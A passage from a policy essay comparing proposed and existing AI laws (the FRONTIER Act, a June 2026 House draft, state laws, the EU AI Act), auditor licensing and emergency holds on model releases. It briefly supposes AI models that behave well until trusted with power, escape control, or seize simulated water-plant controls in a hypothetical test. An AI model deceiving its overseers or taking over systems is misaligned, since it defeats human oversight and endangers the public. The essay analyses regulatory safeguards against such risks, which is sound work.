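The recombinant DNA halt ended better than the others, and a few of its features look useful. It covered named experiments instead of a whole field. Scientists used the time to test the specific risks they feared and published the results. The people who could relax the rules wanted the research to continue, but they had to argue for each change in public.

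Most importantly, scientists only had to show that they could contain a recombinant DNA experiment well enough for its estimated risk, not prove that recombinant DNA was safe, and they could do that within months. This is a partial answer to Barnett. A law that paused AI until a developer could keep its agents inside a test environment despite attacks from an independent team would set a condition that developers might meet. But if the danger is a model that behaves well until people trust it with real power, a strong test environment solves only part of the problem.

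The gain-of-function pause shared some of these features, since it covered a few viruses and officials commissioned a serious study. But it lacked openness, and the public had little reason to trust the committee that came afterwards. Germany's moratorium had a firm end date but no test that a reactor could pass in order to restart. The technical experts' fairly positive findings made little difference.

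These comparisons can't establish a general rule. By Barnett's count, four of the seven moratoria he mentions hardened into lasting bans. Even if the seven were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 90%, with 95% confidence. But he chose cases that people remember, and people remember a lasting ban more easily than a short pause that ended quietly.

Inferring the features of a good pause from three cases is even riskier. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each feature is present in each case. A given feature then has a one in eight chance of being present in the two pauses that ended and absent from the one that didn't. Someone who considers ten such features has a 74% chance of finding at least one that fits this pattern purely by chance.

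The RAC's decision to relax its rules may also have depended more on the level of danger than on the committee's design. It could relax them because mice exposed to the altered bacteria stayed largely healthy. If the bacteria had given the mice tumours, the same open and well-run committee would probably have kept its restrictions for decades, and Barnett would now list recombinant DNA among the moratoria that became entrenched.

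## Legal limits on a regulator with real power

A legislature that gives a public body power over frontier AI can settle many of the rules in advance, whereas the scientists who halted recombinant DNA research worked out most of theirs as they went along. It can limit which dangers the body may act on, how it decides and who else may step in. Each limit makes it somewhat harder for the body to act quickly or secretly.

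Two proposals from the US House of Representatives contain most of these limits. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In July, Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that reworked the draft's rules on frontier AI. The draft relies on audits and fines, while the bill would also let the commerce secretary stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model.

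### What the regulator may decide

A statute with a narrow purpose lists the harms that justify action, so officials can't use a safety power to settle a quarrel. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act only on an imminent "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model assisting with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

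But officials can't act on a harm outside the list until the legislature adds it. The June draft covered cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself, but not help that a model gives people in making cyber weapons. The July bill added such help seven weeks later, but only if it is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that Fable's help didn't count because other public models offered the same help. A court might have disagreed, because a separate exemption for public information excludes anything people can get only from other AI models.

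Published thresholds let developers find out whether the law covers a model before they spend money on it, and stop officials from changing the thresholds to target one company. But developers can train a model to pass a published test. A regulator can avoid this by publishing the capability it worries about and the score that counts as dangerous, while keeping the questions secret, as examination boards do.

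The FRONTIER Act would let an under secretary of commerce raise the law's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. This would prevent the steady expansion that Hanson fears. But as training gets more efficient, dangerous models will start to fall below the computing threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

Neither text restrains the government's own AI, because both exclude "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from catastrophic risk. A stricter law would close this gap by applying the same tests to military and intelligence models, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, could check the results. The main drawback is that every inspector with access to a classified project is another person who could leak it.

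### How a decision begins and ends

Officials who must write down their reasons before they act can't invent them afterwards, as the Pentagon largely did with Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would require a final order to include a written statement of the facts and main reasons, along with the conditions that would end the order. Writing this takes hours or days, and the secretary could black out secrets in the published version.

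The bill has two gaps here. It requires the secretary to assess a model by published methods only if he has published some, so a secretary who publishes none can skip the assessment. It also requires him to publish final orders, but not the provisional ones that come first.

Court review lets someone outside the government reverse a bad decision, which matters most to a company that officials dislike. If a judge has to approve an order before it takes effect, as in Anthropic's draft bill, the company may release the model before the hearing, but if the judge reviews the order months later, the company may already have lost its market. In other disputes, US federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless they extend it.

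The FRONTIER Act gives companies less protection. Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the secretary replaced it with a final one, which could take 45 days. A federal court in Washington would then have to set a schedule within 10 days of a lawsuit, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling.

If a restriction expires automatically, whoever wants to continue it has to make the case again. This prevents a temporary measure from lasting through neglect, though it can also end a restriction the public still needs. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would end after at most 45 days and a final one after 90. The secretary could renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

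Under the June draft, CAISI's legal mandate, the companies' duty to disclose risks and the audits would all end after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft gives nobody the power to stop a model, so expiry would free the companies from audits without taking any dangerous power from officials. A legislature worried about abuse would do better to put the end date on any power to stop models and leave the audits in place.

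### Who else can act

If the same person tests a model and decides on its release, that person may bias the tests towards the decision they want. Separate testers can report a worrying result without defending the delay it causes, although passing on the results takes time and whoever decides may misunderstand them. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside auditors would send their reports to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company couldn't tone them down first. The commerce secretary would decide on emergency orders after consulting the under secretary. But he would also appoint the under secretary without Senate approval, which weakens the separation.

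Requiring reports to the legislature makes it harder to use a power in secret. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of every emergency order within three days, with a classified annex if needed. Sharing the orders more widely raises the risk of leaks. The committees may also ignore what they receive if the president's party runs them, so the requirement would be more useful from January 2027, when Democrats take over the chairs.

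A second body that can act protects against a regulator that goes easy on a company. Both texts would let state attorneys general receive reports and sue for fines, but a state couldn't start a case over a violation while the US attorney general was already suing over it. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could therefore file the case itself and pursue it slowly.

When several bodies can each stop a model on their own, they wrongly block more safe models. Suppose two regulators each miss 10% of dangerous models and wrongly block 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either can block a release, together they miss only 1% of the dangerous models but block 19% of the safe ones. If both must agree to block a release, they block only 1% of the safe models but miss 19% of the dangerous ones. Letting many bodies inspect models and publish their findings, but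 only one or two stop a release, blocks fewer safe models than letting all of them stop it.

### Licensed private auditors

A government can also set the goal itself and license private auditors to inspect the companies. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. Auditing firms can pay salaries that ministries can't, and competing firms may find faults that a single agency would miss. The government then has to check a few auditors instead of every model.

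The June draft would work as follows.

1. An organisation sends CAISI a plan of its tests and methods, with evidence that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. CAISI grants a licence if it finds the plan good enough.
3. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue hires a licensed auditor and opens its unredacted records, staff and systems to it.
4. The auditor reports to CAISI every six months, and the company replies within 30 days.
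5. If the auditor finds a violation, it can refer the company to the attorney general, who can sue for up to $1 million a day.

The draft would let CAISI discipline the auditors but not stop a release. It would also forbid CAISI to publish much of what companies share with it unless the companies consent.

The auditors would have to judge whether a company follows its own safety rules and whether those rules are good enough. The first task is close to ordinary auditing, because the company has written the rules down. The second is much harder, and two honest auditors could disagree.

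The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly check on whether developers follow their own rules if they have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed auditor to judge the rules themselves. The auditor's review would cover models a company uses only internally, so it could have covered the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Developers would also have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

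States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety rules and normally gives them 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such state requirement for frontier models, according to Mondaq.

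California legislators have also considered two lighter systems. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private organisations to certify models. Certification would be voluntary, but it would give developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Developers would therefore have a good reason to take part, but also a reason to pay for a lenient certificate. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Customers could then avoid auditors with a bad record, but a registered auditor wouldn't necessarily be competent.

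In most of these systems the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Under that arrangement, auditors in Gujarat reported false pollution readings, and financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year.

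Public inspection may have improved private auditing, but it hasn't made it reliable. In 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and banned those auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that about 46% of the audits they reviewed were based on too little evidence, although they deliberately pick risky audits to review.

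Supporters of licensing reply that an auditor can lose much more than one client. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Suppose a frank report carries a 50% chance of losing a client worth $20 million, and the licence is worth $200 million. The frank report costs the auditor $10 million on average, so leniency is more profitable if it carries less than a 5% chance of losing the licence.

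Catastrophes are too rare to create a risk that high, so the threat works only if somebody regularly repeats the auditors' tests. The bill allows the under secretary to order these repeat tests but doesn't require them. The rule could also lead auditors to warn about everything to protect their licences.

Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe couldn't sue a licensed auditor except over wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, few firms might take the work, but with it, losing the licence is almost the only penalty an auditor faces. The bill also forbids payments that depend on the result of the yearly check, and leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed auditors to later regulations. A company could still switch to a more lenient auditor. The method of assigning and paying auditors tested in Gujarat would do more to address this.

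### Five arrangements compared

The table compares the safeguards in five laws and proposals. "Open" marks points that aren't settled in Sanders and Casar's summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act or in Mondaq's summaries of the Illinois law and Executive Order 14409.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Executive Order 14409 | Great American AI Act (June draft) | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
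|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main power | Ban, pause, charters and approvals | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Compulsory audits by licensed auditors | Compulsory yearly audits | Demand information, fine, restrict sales |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes | No | No | Open | Yes, within the EU |
| Narrow purpose | Broad definitions | Yes, cybersecurity | Yes, listed catastrophes | Open | Partly, "systemic risk" is broad |
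| Published threshold | For the pause, but the ban is less clear | No, classified | Yes | Yes, computing power | Yes, though the Commission can add models |
| Written reasons from officials | Open | Open | No general duty | Open | Yes |
| Court review | Open | No rights a company can enforce | Yes, fines need a lawsuit | Open | Yes |
| Automatic expiry | None for the ban, and conditions but no date for the pause | Open, but a president can revoke it | Three years | Open | None |
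| Tester separate from decider | Open | No, the NSA director does both | Yes | Auditors are independent, the rest is open | Partly, outside experts can raise alerts |
| Binds the government's own AI | Open | No | No | Open | Not military or security systems |
| Reports to the legislature | Open | Open | Yearly from 2028 | Open | Periodic reviews |
| More than one body can act | Open | No, all agencies answer to the president | Yes, including state attorneys general | Open | Mostly the Commission alone |

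The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act grants the most power and has the fewest settled safeguards. General US administrative law would fill some of the gaps, but the Act's sponsors would do better to fill them in the text. The June draft has most of the safeguards but lacks the power to stop a release, for which they are most needed. The EU AI Act grants that power and has better protections against abuse than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but it doesn't cover military AI.

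### Ten days before a release

Suppose a tester reports that a new model took over the simulated controls of a water plant in 6 of 20 attempts. No earlier model had done this, and the company plans to release the new one in ten days. One hypothetical law lets an official delay the release once, for up to 30 days, with written reasons and a fast appeal, while another sets no such limits and leaves the matter to the official's discretion.

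| Day | With a 30-day hold | With open discretion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tester sends the result to the regulator and the company | The tester sends the result to the official |
| 2 | The official checks it against a published threshold, holds the model until day 32 and explains what would end the hold | The official issues an order, asks quietly for a delay or does nothing |
| 5 | Congress receives a copy | Nobody else needs to know |
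| 9 | A judge with a security clearance hears the company's appeal and keeps the hold in place | The company looks for allies near the president |
| 14 | A second team tests new safeguards and sees no takeover in 60 attempts | The official decides whether anyone should test again |
| 15 | The official lifts the hold and the company releases the model | The model is on sale, delayed or banned with no end date |

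In this version the hold delays the release by only five days. Sixty attempts without a takeover are consistent with a true takeover rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence, so somebody has to judge whether that is low enough. If the new safeguards fail, the hold lasts until day 32, 22 days after the planned release. The official then needs new evidence and a judge's approval to extend the hold.

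An able and honest official with open discretion could do better. A phone call on day 1 might get the safeguards fixed by day 6, with no court papers for a hostile government to study. But the same discretion lets an official ignore the result because the company is an ally, or keep a ban in place because the company's chief executive criticised the president. Outsiders would struggle to tell which of these had happened.

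The hold also needs a rule for an official who decides not to act, such as a duty to explain the decision in writing. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary wouldn't have to reply.

When the secretary does act, the bill falls between the two imaginary laws. A company that asked for a hearing on the first day would get a decision within 30 days, and the provisional order would end by day 37 unless a final one replaced it. The secretary, or a hearing officer he chose, would judge the challenge to his own order. If he then let the order lapse, no court could review it except on constitutional grounds. The 18-day ban on Fable and Mythos would fit within those 37 days. Under the bill, Anthropic could at least have seen the evidence and would have known what it had to do to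 end the ban.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Orders that broke this rule would be unenforceable. But officials could avoid the rule by calling a risk serious rather than imminent, or by giving another reason, such as trade policy.

### Pre-emption of state law

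A federal law that overrides, or pre-empts, state law can reduce the number of bodies able to act. Technology companies have lobbied for pre-emption. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute argues in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that a patchwork of state rules could disrupt innovation at a critical time. The Senate once rejected a broad form of pre-emption by 99 votes to 1.

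President Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones within 90 days, and the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them. The Commerce review then stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the president also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue.

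The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about advanced AI. Transformer concluded that the pre-emption clause left the draft with almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

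The FRONTIER Act would block a shorter list of state rules, on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, but with no end date. The block would apply to rules that impose "new" duties on developers, so lawyers could argue about whether existing state laws survive. Timing is a bigger problem, because the block would start as soon as the bill became law, while companies would have a year to publish their safety rules and longer to hire licensed auditors. In the meantime, companies might not face an audit requirement from either the states or the federal government.

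Congress could avoid the gap by making each federal duty start before the matching state duty ends. It could also override fewer state laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed to override only state laws that conflict with her bill, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. A fair objection is that companies would then have to satisfy the strictest state, so legislators in California or Illinois could set rules for the whole country. But stronger state laws are also the best protection if the federal government stops enforcing its own.

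### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat votes for an ordinary bill, they still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster and pass it. To override a veto, they need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Losing him would make those Republican votes harder to get.

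The measures most likely to pass mostly concern information and security. Wiblin thinks both parties might back a duty to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and that whistleblower protections might win supermajorities. Other provisions could go into bills that a president finds hard to veto, such as the yearly defence bill. Wiblin suggests funding for CAISI, and Congress could add a requirement that CAISI publish its findings.

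Congress can take some steps without the president's signature. The Senate can question or reject nominees. Either house can hold hearings and make company staff answer under oath. Wiblin would ask which models the companies are training, how much computing power they use and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety results. A committee could ask the Commerce Department similar questions about its June order. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of incidents as they happen. The caucus has no legal powers, but it could help Congress understand the answers it gets.

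Supporters of stronger rules will be disappointed if Congress only requires reporting and inspections, but regulators need both before they can make good use of a power to stop models.

Wiblin believes these steps won't be enough and that only another shock is likely to produce the votes for more. He thinks the public might then welcome interference with AI companies for its own sake, and he wants people to draft good legislation beforehand. Legislators should draft the safeguards beforehand too, because an angry majority will have little patience for a company's right of appeal.

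### When the government ignores the law

Even well-drafted limits can fail if a government disregards them. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't return the inspectors to their jobs, partly because the president could have sent the notice and fired them again.

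A government can also ignore a law by not enforcing it. Congress banned the Chinese-owned app TikTok from January 2025 unless its owner sold it, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban. Trump told officials not to enforce it and kept extending the deadline until a deal for the American business closed a year later.

An administration could treat the FRONTIER Act the same way. Audits by licensed auditors would start only a year after officials licensed the first auditor with room for a client. If officials never licensed one, the audits would never begin, but the bill would still stop states from imposing new audits of their own.

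Critics who conclude that safeguards fail when people need them most are more clearly right when a government does too little than when it does too much. A company under an unlawful ban has money, lawyers and a product to defend, and a court can declare the ban unenforceable. When officials fail to stop a dangerous model, there may be no victim yet to bring a case. Since a 1985 Supreme Court decision, US courts have also presumed that they can't review an agency's choice not to enforce a law.

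Legislators can reduce this imbalance by deciding in advance what happens when officials do nothing. For example, the law could require a tester to send its report to Congress and the state attorneys general if the regulator hasn't answered it in writing within ten days. A government that wanted to suppress the report would then have to order the tester to break the law, which is riskier than ignoring the report.
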